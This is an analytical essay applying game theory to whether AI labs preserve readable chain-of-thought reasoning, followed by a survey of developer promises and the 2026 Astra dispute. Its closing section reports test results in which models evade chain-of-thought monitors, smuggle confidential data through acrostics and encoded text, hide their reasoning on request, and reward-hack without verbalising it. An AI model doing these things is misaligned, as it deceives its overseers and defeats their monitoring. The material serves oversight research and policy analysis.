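In the first version of the example, each defecting laboratory adds the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that the first defector adds 9 units of harm to everyone and each later one adds only 1. If all four defect, the total is still 12 and each laboratory still ends at −16.

If everyone else keeps, a laboratory that drops now gets 10 − 4 − 9 = −3, so it would rather keep. If even one rival has already dropped, the worst of the harm has happened, and dropping brings 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 more than keeping. Both "all keep" and "all drop" are now Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. This is called an assurance game because each player will cooperate if it is sure enough that the others will. It is also known as the Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts,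 while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

A laboratory loses 3 if it drops readable reasoning while all three rivals keep it, and gains 5 if it drops it after a rival has. It should therefore keep it only if it thinks the chance that all three rivals are keeping it is above 5 in 8, or 62.5%. If it judges each rival separately, it needs to be about 86% confident in each. Suppose it is 95% confident in each, which gives an 86% chance that all three are keeping it. If a press report then cuts its confidence in one rival to 60%, the combined chance falls to 54% and the laboratory drops readable reasoning, even if the report was wrong.

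This explains why the Astra dispute led some people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, to worry about a race towards models whose reasoning can't be monitored. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) covers the dispute, which was among people who had helped write the 2025 position paper. A false rumour about a competitor's architecture could start such a race in an assurance game, but it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where every lab was going to drop readable reasoning anyway.

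If the first laboratory to defect caused all the harm and later defectors added none, readable reasoning would be what economists call a weakest-link good, whose level depends on whoever contributes least. The standard example is a sea wall, where water comes in at the lowest section and neighbours gain nothing by building theirs higher.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats the situation as close to an assurance game. It argues that most frontier developers appear to think monitorability is important, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will do the same, which shared disclosure would provide. Disclosure is a suitable remedy if this is right, but in a prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing unless somebody acts on what it reveals. The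 paper is cautious about how far reputation alone can make disclosure effective, since OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

Which version of the game fits the laboratories probably depends on the kind of harm. Ordinary accidents should increase roughly in proportion to the number of hard-to-monitor models in use, as in the first version. But one careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster that turned the public against the whole industry, or to create an agent that nobody could stop. Neither version can be ruled out, because most of the harm so far has come from ordinary accidents, while most of the fear about losing chains of thought concerns catastrophes like these.

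### When the game repeats

Laboratories release new models every few months, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose all four agree to a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, in which each keeps its models' reasoning readable as long as the others do, and stops for good once it discovers a breach.

Return to the first version of the example, and let δ be the weight that a laboratory gives to the next period. If δ is 0.8, one unit next period is worth 0.8 of a unit now, a unit in the period after that is worth 0.64, and so on. A breach goes unseen for L periods. During that time the defector gains 3 a period, and from then on it gets −16 a period, along with everyone else. In today's terms, its total is:

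3 × (1 − δ^L) ÷ (1 − δ) − 16 × δ^L ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement brings zero. Breaking it is therefore no better than keeping it when 3 × (1 − δ^L) ≤ 16 × δ^L, which simplifies to:

δ^L ≥ 3/19

The right-hand side is about 0.158. With δ = 0.8, the condition holds for a delay of up to eight periods, since 0.8⁸ is 0.168 and 0.8⁹ is 0.134. With δ = 0.5, it holds for up to two periods, since 0.5² is 0.25 and 0.5³ is 0.125. If a period is three months, patient laboratories could tolerate breaches that stay hidden for up to two years, but impatient ones would need to find them within six months.

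A laboratory will give little weight to the next period if it wants quick profits, expects to be bankrupt by then, or expects to be so far ahead that its rivals' reactions no longer matter. It will also do so if readable reasoning may stop being useful whatever anyone does. If there is an even chance of that each period, δ cannot be higher than 0.5, however patient the managers are. A known end date would be worse still. In the last period there is no future punishment to fear, so everyone drops. Everyone can foresee this, so they have no reason to keep in the period before, and the agreement unravels back to the start. Defenders of the chain of thought who call it a temporary safeguard are probably right, but an agreement to protect it is easier to sustain if nobody knows exactly when it will stop being useful.

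Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies share evidence and submit to outside review about every six months. On the example's figures, that would be barely often enough to keep the impatient laboratories cooperating, even if every report were accurate and rivals reacted at once. The proposal also covers internal prototypes that are close to the frontier, partly because a company loses less by dropping an architecture early. L therefore starts during research, possibly long before any customer sees the model. The example also ignores that a company has more to lose by going back once it has built on an unreadable design for a year.

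### Why retaliation is a poor safeguard

The threat in a grim trigger is credible because once one laboratory drops readable reasoning, each of the others gains by dropping it too. But carrying out the threat destroys the readability that the agreement was meant to protect. Retaliation raises the number of hard-to-monitor models from one to four. The payoff to each of the three laboratories that kept the agreement falls from −6.3 to −16, and people outside the industry face four times the risk. Retaliatory tariffs also hurt bystanders, but a government can reverse a tariff quickly, while a laboratory would have to train new models to restore readability.

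For that reason, the other three might prefer to talk the defector round. If the defector expects this, the threat loses its force.

A shorter punishment does less damage, and it can still deter a breach if detection is quick. With δ = 0.8 and a breach detected within three periods, a single period in which all four drop makes the breach unprofitable. If detection takes eight periods, the punishment has to last twelve. Early detection therefore matters more than the basic condition suggests, since it limits the harm from enforcement as well as from the breach. A penalty that falls on the defector alone, such as a fine or the loss of a contract, would be better still. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 a period, if it were certain to be imposed, would remove the temptation without making anyone else's reasoning harder to read.

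Mistakes make retaliation more dangerous. Askell and colleagues concede that their analysis is too simple because it assumes that companies defect on purpose and can see clearly what the others have done. In practice, a company may defect without meaning to, and there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. This gap is serious for chains of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, so even if four laboratories all chose to keep their models' reasoning readable, readability would still decline, and each might mistake the decline at another company for a breach.

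Suppose each of the four has a 5% chance per period of an innocent loss that looks like defection to the others. Under a grim trigger, the agreement would then last a little over five periods on average, even though nobody had broken it. Drawing on Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop an error from setting off a spiral of distrust. But laboratories that forgive accidents will also forgive deliberate breaches that resemble them.

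### The number of laboratories

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups find it harder than small ones to provide themselves with a shared good, partly because each member of a larger group receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution. The example as it stands doesn't have this effect. Every laboratory bears the same 3 units of harm from each defection, so the private gain from dropping is 3 however many laboratories there are.

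The gain from defecting does grow with the number of laboratories, as Olson predicted, if a defection causes a fixed loss that the whole industry shares. If that loss is 12, each of n laboratories bears 12 ÷ n, and a defector gains 10 − 4 − 12 ÷ n. A defector therefore gains nothing in an industry of two laboratories, 3 in an industry of four and 5 in an industry of twelve. A loss of public trust that shrank the whole market for AI would work roughly like this, with each company losing in proportion to its sales.

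Olson's other reason was that members of a small group notice when one of them stops contributing. This makes L shorter in the repeated game. There are few enough frontier laboratories for each to watch the others, and staff move between them, which should help. But they would have to notice a change inside secret software. Olson thought that medium-sized groups, in which no single member would provide the good alone but defections are still noticeable, might succeed or fail depending on how well they organised. The frontier AI industry seems to be a group of this kind.

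### A model of a race

In the four-laboratory example nobody wins outright, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one team builds the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

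If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. A higher μ makes everyone safer, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping. With μ = 3, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 0.5 |
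|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 48% | 28% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, so at full enmity (e = 1) a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that does not know how close its rivals are cannot match its precautions so closely to its lead.

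Disclosure could still be a remedy, because the information in the model is about capability, whereas the laboratories in the assurance game need to know whether their rivals are keeping their systems' reasoning readable. Knowing that can hold an agreement together. Some measurements reveal both, however. A report that a competitor's system solves hard problems without writing anything down is a warning about monitorability, but it also reveals how strong that system is and what its developer has found possible. Giving outsiders the full figures and rivals only a verdict would limit what rivals learn about capability.

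The race model also fits chains of thought imperfectly because it has a finishing line and only the winner's precautions matter. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that being first may not be worth much, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A smaller advantage from being first means less temptation to cut corners. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which make the companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, such pressures increase the 3 units that a defector brings on itself.

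The two works agree that a laboratory with a comfortable lead can take precautions and still stay ahead, while one that is only just ahead gains more by dropping them.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a company more willing to cooperate. It trusts the others to cooperate, it expects a large gain if everyone does, it loses little if it cooperates alone, it gains little by exploiting the others, and it would suffer badly if everyone defected. They derive these from a comparison of expected values. If p is the probability that the other side cooperates, a company should cooperate when:

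p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (it cooperates alone) > p × (it defects alone) + (1 − p) × (both defect)

With several rivals, p becomes the chance that all of them cooperate, assuming that otherwise exactly one defects. In the four-laboratory dilemma, no value of p satisfies the inequality, because the right-hand side is always 3 higher. Trust matters only once something else has changed the payoffs, as in the assurance game. Askell and colleagues make the related point that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not the other way round. If it is unclear which game the laboratories are in, changing the payoffs is the safer remedy.

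Repetition alone can change the payoffs. The fraction 3/19 combines two of the five factors. A laboratory gains 3 by exploiting the others, and 19 is that gain plus the 16 it loses when everyone defects. When the condition holds, each laboratory wants to keep the agreement as long as it believes the others will. The repeated dilemma has then become an assurance game, and trust is useful again.

Askell and colleagues also warn against taking a model of purely profit-seeking companies too literally. The people who run AI companies and work in them care what their products do, and treating them as if they don't care can be self-fulfilling. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety bars. In the example, a laboratory that kept its reasoning readable after all three rivals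 had dropped theirs would end at −19 instead of −16. A company whose leaders cared enough about the harm to outsiders might accept that loss, but it would be unwise to rely on all four having such leaders.

### Unequal rivals

Real laboratories differ in size, which affects how tempted each one is to defect. In the version where a defection loses the industry 12 units, shared in proportion to sales, a company with half the market loses 6, so it gains 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 by defecting. A company with a tenth of the market loses only 1.2, so it gains 10 − 4 − 1.2 = 4.8. Olson saw this pattern in many groups and called it a tendency for the small to exploit the great, because the largest member has the most reason to provide the shared good and the others can leave it to do so.

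If the small company defected, it would gain 4.8 units, while its rivals would be worse off by 20.8, counting lost business and harm. The rivals could therefore compensate it for keeping its reasoning readable and still come out far ahead. Askell and colleagues note that such redistribution makes cooperation more likely when not everyone gains directly from cooperating. Cash payments between competitors would be awkward, but the larger companies could give away monitoring tools or training methods that make readable reasoning cheaper to preserve, such as Bakker and Anwar's.

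Laboratories differ in more than size. A small laboratory that specialises in safety-critical work might value readable text more than a large one that sells cheap chatbots. A large laboratory could be the first to give up readability if a close competitor threatens its lead, as the race model predicts.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among leading companies would leave out some developers, including many that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* claims only that American frontier developers need assurance about one another. ByteDance's looped Ouro models show that open-weight developers already work on the relevant architectures, though at a small scale. After releasing an open-weight model, a developer cannot take it back or make its users run a monitor.

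Suppose a fifth developer, which has signed nothing, drops readable reasoning and takes 10 units of business equally from the four laboratories. Each of them loses 2.5 in business and 3 in harm, and they have no agreement that lets them punish the fifth developer. Their own agreement need not collapse in the first version of the example, because the outsider affects a member equally whether that member keeps or drops readable reasoning. The gain from defecting is still 3 and the loss if all four members defect is still 16, so the agreement holds under the same condition as before.

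When most of the harm comes with the first defector, the outsider does much more damage. It has already caused the 9 units of harm that made each member reluctant to drop first, so a member now gains 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 by following. Without the outsider, the four needed only confidence in one another to cooperate. Repetition could still sustain their cooperation through threats, but with δ = 0.8 they would have to discover a breach within four periods.

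How much an outsider matters therefore depends on whether its models are capable enough to cause the harm everyone fears. A developer well behind the frontier may take some customers without making the members' restraint pointless, but this changes as it catches up. If the outsider releases an open-weight model, the members can examine it directly. Redwood Research wants companies to apply their method for measuring opaque serial depth to open-weight models and publish the results. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computing steps before a model must produce something readable. Publishing these measurements would at least stop rumours about what the outsiders had built, though it would give the members no power over them.

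### The size of the tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an earlier IAPS report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, also describes a coordination problem, in which developers give up readable reasoning for fear that others will outcompete them. They argue that the remedy depends on the size of the monitorability tax compared with the benefits to society of keeping models monitorable. The remedies they consider range from voluntary agreements between companies to agreements between states.

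The example can make this claim more exact if we suppose that a laboratory that drops readable reasoning takes no business from its rivals but saves money on computing. This saving is the tax it avoids. The other figures are the same as in the first version, and each defection also does 20 units of harm to people outside the industry. If the saving is below 7, each laboratory keeps its reasoning readable out of self-interest. Between 7 and 16, each is tempted to drop it, but all four would be worse off if they all did, so an agreement among them could work. Above 16, the laboratories do better when all of them drop it, so they have no reason to want an agreement. The public would still lose unless the saving exceeded 36, so between 16 and 36 only an outside authority could preserve the property. Above 36, even a perfectly informed government would let the laboratories drop readable reasoning,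 unless the government cared about something the figures leave out.

Delaney and colleagues are right that the size of the tax matters, but the remedy also depends on where the gain comes from. In the original example, the 10 units came from rivals, so the laboratories as a group gained nothing by dropping the property, however large that figure was. By contrast, all four can benefit at once from a saving on computing. A method that mainly wins customers from competitors is therefore a better subject for an agreement between companies than one that makes AI cheaper for everybody, even if a single company would make the same profit from each.

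A larger tax also leaves less time to catch a defector. If defecting saves S units, with S between 7 and 16, the condition for a stable agreement becomes δ^L ≥ (S − 7) ÷ 9. With δ = 0.8, a breach can go unseen for up to nine periods when the saving is 8, four when it is 10, and one when it is 13. When the saving is 15, the agreement fails unless the others can respond before the defector has gained anything.

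## What AI developers have promised

Real developers have been much less definite about what counts as dropping readable reasoning than the four-laboratory example assumed. Most of what they have published on the subject is recommendations, often from employees speaking for themselves. A company could follow nearly all of these and still release a model with unreadable reasoning.

### The 2025 position paper

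Forty-one people wrote the July 2025 position paper, including eleven who worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and the start-up Magic had one author each, and the other fifteen were from the UK institute, universities and independent research groups. None worked at xAI or a Chinese developer. The four outside endorsers included John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, two newer competitors. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper committed no company to anything, though some, such as Pachocki and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, have a large say in what their companies build.

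Korbak and colleagues ask developers to devise good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Their examples leave a lot to the developer's judgement. A company whose new architecture lacks a monitorable chain of thought might consider whether to go ahead with it and, if it deploys the model, record the decision in the system card. If monitorability falls during training, the company might go back to an earlier saved version. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability if the model's alignment improves dramatically.

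A developer could therefore follow every recommendation in the paper and still build a model that reasons almost entirely in its internal numbers, as long as it measured the loss of readability, decided that the gain was worth it, and published its reasons. It would not need to publish an explanation for an internal prototype that never reaches customers.

The 2025 paper does not propose a ban on latent reasoning or a minimum monitorability score. It treats how monitorable a model must be as an open research question, and explains why a monitor's accuracy cannot settle it. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again, while one that does well in ordinary use may fail against an agent that is trying to evade it. That was a fair reason not to set a minimum in 2025. Somebody could now set one using OpenAI's later metric, though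 a model's score would depend on which monitor was used.

They also make no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought. Users who saw it could report problems, but showing it to them would create the pressure that OpenAI tried to avoid by hiding it.

### "All else equal"

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms for developers. Two of them, publishing monitorability evaluations and treating monitorability as a key safety feature, are close to the position paper's recommendations. The other two, which both begin with "all else equal", go further by naming things to avoid. Developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and should prefer architectures that need written text for long serial reasoning.

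Suppose a developer is choosing between an ordinary transformer and a looped model. If the two cost the same and perform equally well, the norm favours the ordinary one. If the looped model is 20% cheaper to run, all else is no longer equal and the norm doesn't apply. Developers are interested in latent reasoning because they expect it to be cheaper or better, so the norm, read literally, covers only a choice they will rarely face.

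On a more generous reading, developers should give the loss of monitorability heavy weight, and the Forum does call it a "significant con" of latent reasoning architectures. But the Forum does not say how much weight, and it adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The norm is still of some use, since a safety researcher inside a company could cite it to demand a reason for a new architecture, but a rival could not use it to show that the company had broken its word.

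The norm on architectures applies only until interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a similar level of insight. roon expects this within a year, but Greenblatt does not. A company that agreed with roon could decide in good faith that the norm had expired while its competitors still felt bound by it.

### What the companies say for themselves

In December 2025, OpenAI called on researchers across the industry to preserve chain-of-thought monitorability "as long as possible". It said that accepting the monitorability tax might become necessary for safe deployment, and that it planned to use its new evaluations to inform its decisions about models and data. This plan does not commit OpenAI to any particular decision, whatever the evaluations show.

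Pachocki describes something firmer, writing that since o1-preview OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". An engineer could tell whether a training run had followed that rule. But reasoning is becoming harder to separate from other output, because models now mix it with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and the developer has to supervise many of those messages. OpenAI could therefore keep to the rule and still train directly on a growing share of the text that a monitor reads. The rule also doesn't restrict architecture, so a looped model that leaves its reasoning out of the text would comply as long as nobody had graded the text it did produce.

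By November 2026, OpenAI was calling monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. It said it had relied on the chain of thought "so far", but that monitorability might also come from watching a model's actions or internal activity. This commits OpenAI to being able to monitor its models by some means, much as roon suggested, but not specifically to keeping their reasoning readable. That would be sensible if tools for reading internal activity were ready.

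Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who both worked on the position paper, wrote the essay *The case for reasoning transparency*. The DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, introduces it with "We must strive to keep that window open." The Institute also warns readers not to take its essays as Google's official view. Like Pachocki, the Institute uses the verb "strive", so it promises only effort. If a company lost readable reasoning, it would be very hard to prove that the company had not tried to keep it.

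Anthropic's most concrete recent step is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. They could presumably check compliance with a rule about readable reasoning as easily as with any other rule.

Some developers let outsiders see their models' reasoning, regardless of what they have promised. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, had given outsiders the full chain of thought. That helps anyone studying those models, but competitors cannot learn from it how either company will design its next one.

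### Four tests of a promise

To rely on a rival's promise, a company needs to know what the rival must not do, how much of it would count as a breach, who will check, and what happens after a breach. The table shows whether the main statements about readable reasoning specify these four things.

| Statement | Forbidden act | Threshold | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | None; developers should weigh monitorability | None; an open research question | None; developers report on themselves | None |
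| OpenAI, December 2025 | None | None; "as long as possible" | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Two practices to avoid, "all else equal" | None | None; developers report on themselves | None |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Supervising the reasoning process | None | None | None |

A promise that met all four criteria might commit signatories not to use or release any model that scores below 0.75 on an agreed set of monitorability tests. METR would run the tests with a monitor it chose. If a model failed, the signatory would withdraw it from both internal and external use until it passed. The 0.75 threshold is invented, and choosing a real one would be hard, but competitors could tell whether a company had kept such a promise.

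Adding a checker to the existing statements would achieve much less than producing more evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, would rather outside investigators first produce and publish far more evidence. She also argues that competitors find it very difficult, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from published papers, system cards and risk reports. If she is right, the request to publish monitorability results may be the most useful part of the position paper, provided that companies publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

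### "We will if others will"

A company that fears being undercut can promise to keep its models' reasoning readable for as long as named competitors do the same.

Conditional promises suit an assurance game well. In that version of the four-laboratory example, a laboratory that had promised unconditionally would lose 5 units in every period after a rival defected, while one that had promised conditionally would lose them only until it discovered the breach. The others also have good reason to believe a conditional promise, because a laboratory whose rivals are all keeping their reasoning readable gains nothing by breaking its word. Such promises can therefore give the laboratories the confidence they need in one another.

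A conditional promise does very little in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a developer is better off defecting even when every rival has met the condition. Such a promise can work when the game is repeated. The grim trigger strategy is itself a conditional promise to cooperate until a rival defects, and then to defect in every later round.

Conditional promises can also leave everybody waiting. If four laboratories each say "I will if you will" and none of them starts, none has broken its promise. Crowdfunding sites deal with this problem by collecting pledges and taking the money only if the total reaches a target. A pledge on readable reasoning could work similarly, taking effect on a fixed date once all four laboratories had signed, so that none would risk anything by signing first.

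The parties also have to be able to observe the condition. A contributor to the online thread *akash's shortform*, writing about a mutual pause in AI development, points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly carried on could take the lead. A credible pause would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. For readable reasoning, the Forum's clause about interpretability roughly specifies what would lift the obligation, but none of the statements in the table specifies who would decide.

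### The pacing statements of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three competitors backed him within nine hours. The essay was about the speed of AI progress, not the readability of reasoning, but the two problems are alike, since a company that slows down alone loses business to those that don't. A general slowdown would also make the monitorability tax easier to bear, because each company would have less to fear from falling slightly behind.

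All three replies agreed with Amodei, but none made an offer or said what the company would do if the others slowed down. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now runs the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Altman did tell employees OpenAI was considering slower development, and notes that Amodei was writing in a personal capacity.

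Amodei's essay does contain a condition, but it concerns China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead companies under authoritarian governments, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, American companies could slow down by up to nine months. The limit depends on what Chinese developers can do, regardless of what they promise. It is also hard to measure, so any company that wanted to speed up again could cite an impressive Chinese model as its reason. China called the appeals a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

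An earlier statement comes closer to a conditional promise. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. Schulman, who signed, said the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because each laboratory needs to know that the others also prefer joint restraint, and that they know the same about everyone else. The employees could supply some of that knowledge, but they could not commit their employers to restraint.

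David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded to the September statements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. That doesn't follow, since a company may sincerely want to slow down with others but refuse to do it alone. But such a company would lose almost nothing by publishing a conditional promise that named the competitors and the terms. Until it does, outsiders have little way to distinguish it from a company that only wants the credit.

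Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown that froze the companies in their current positions would suit the leader. It could still be good for everyone else, but competitors who are behind would want terms that didn't keep them there.

### How the promises have held

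Companies have done best at publishing. Within months of the position paper, system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability, which pleased Korbak. The companies have since published some unflattering results, including a sharp rise in unverbalised reward hacks during the training of Gemini 4 Argon.

There is much less sign that the results have changed what companies release. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and released it anyway. None of the statements in the table forbade this. OpenAI did break its own rule against supervising the reasoning when it accidentally graded chains of thought, and the public knows this because the company investigated and disclosed it. The disclosure was candid, but it also means that the public has relied on OpenAI to report its own breaches of the one rule that forbids a specific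 act.

Promises about AI safety in general have sometimes been more definite. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among them, so companies with little or no part in the position paper have been willing to sign joint statements. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for ignoring them.

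Anthropic went further than most by committing to pause unilaterally, but it removed that commitment in February 2026. This kind of promise is the most exposed to competition, because the company that makes it has to stop even if nobody else does. Five months later Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, signed the employees' statement about the pressure not to slow down alone, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow. These actions fit a company in an assurance game, which wants joint restraint but won't hold back alone. They also fit a company that found its promise burdensome and preferred to support a slowdown that required nothing of it until others joined. An observer could tell these explanations apart only if competitors made a firm offer to slow down and Anthropic had to answer it.

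Companies sometimes hold back without having promised to. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after their models misbehaved in 2026. Competitors cannot plan around this kind of restraint, because they learn of it afterwards and cannot know whether it will happen again.

Amodei's view of what voluntary action can achieve seems to have shifted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he describes Anthropic's strategy since its founding as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes others compete on safety. For this to keep reasoning readable, customers would have to care about monitorability and be able to compare companies' scores, which they cannot do until developers agree on common tests. He now thinks investing in risk prevention is not enough unless the pace of development also slows. By November, in *We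 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing principles for legislation and listing Anthropic's voluntary measures as steps towards them.

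## The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model

By the summer of 2026, several developers had said they valued readable reasoning, but none had said how much latent reasoning would be too much. The lack of a stated limit became a public problem on 1 September, when a technology news site reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, would reveal less of its thinking. Within five days, OpenAI's chief scientist disputed the alarm, the company released Astra along with some unflattering measurements, and the chief scientist published an essay conceding that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models was weakening.

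### The leak and the reply

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that recurrent depth, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything, had improved Astra's performance but would make it and similar models harder to monitor. The report added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might adopt the technique and push it further.

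Many early reactions overlooked that qualification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a non-profit that works on AI standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, also wrote of a red line, and noted that OpenAI had admitted that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

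Pachocki replied on X about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that he wanted to stop confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". He said OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the post.

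The number reassured some people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, had called the story very bad if true, but now welcomed what seemed to be only a minor increase in depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, though he thought a slide towards many loops would be "super bad". In the earlier example, a model that can do 100 steps per pass has to stop and write five times during a 600-step proof. If it could do 200 steps per pass, it would stop only twice, so a monitor would have less to read, but the model would still depend on its notes.

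Pachocki did not give the figure rivals would most have wanted, which was how Astra's depth compared with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could have been more than twice as deep as Sol. Outsiders also could not check the figure he did give.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than Sol but described it as better aligned, meaning more inclined to act as people intend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results behind both claims.

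| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about its chain of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such instructions in the UK institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems it could solve without writing any reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors that a monitor of the chain of thought caught, when the model was trying to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
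| Attacked a forbidden target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI first ran Guan and colleagues' tests, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that saw everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap largely disappeared when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion.

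A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential company figures. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually left conspicuous blocks of encoded text. OpenAI concluded that Astra scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding the violation, not because it was less inclined to hide it.

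Other tests measured how well Astra could disguise its reasoning on request. In one, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, then gave the correct answer. Sol, given the same instruction, wrote about the question anyway.

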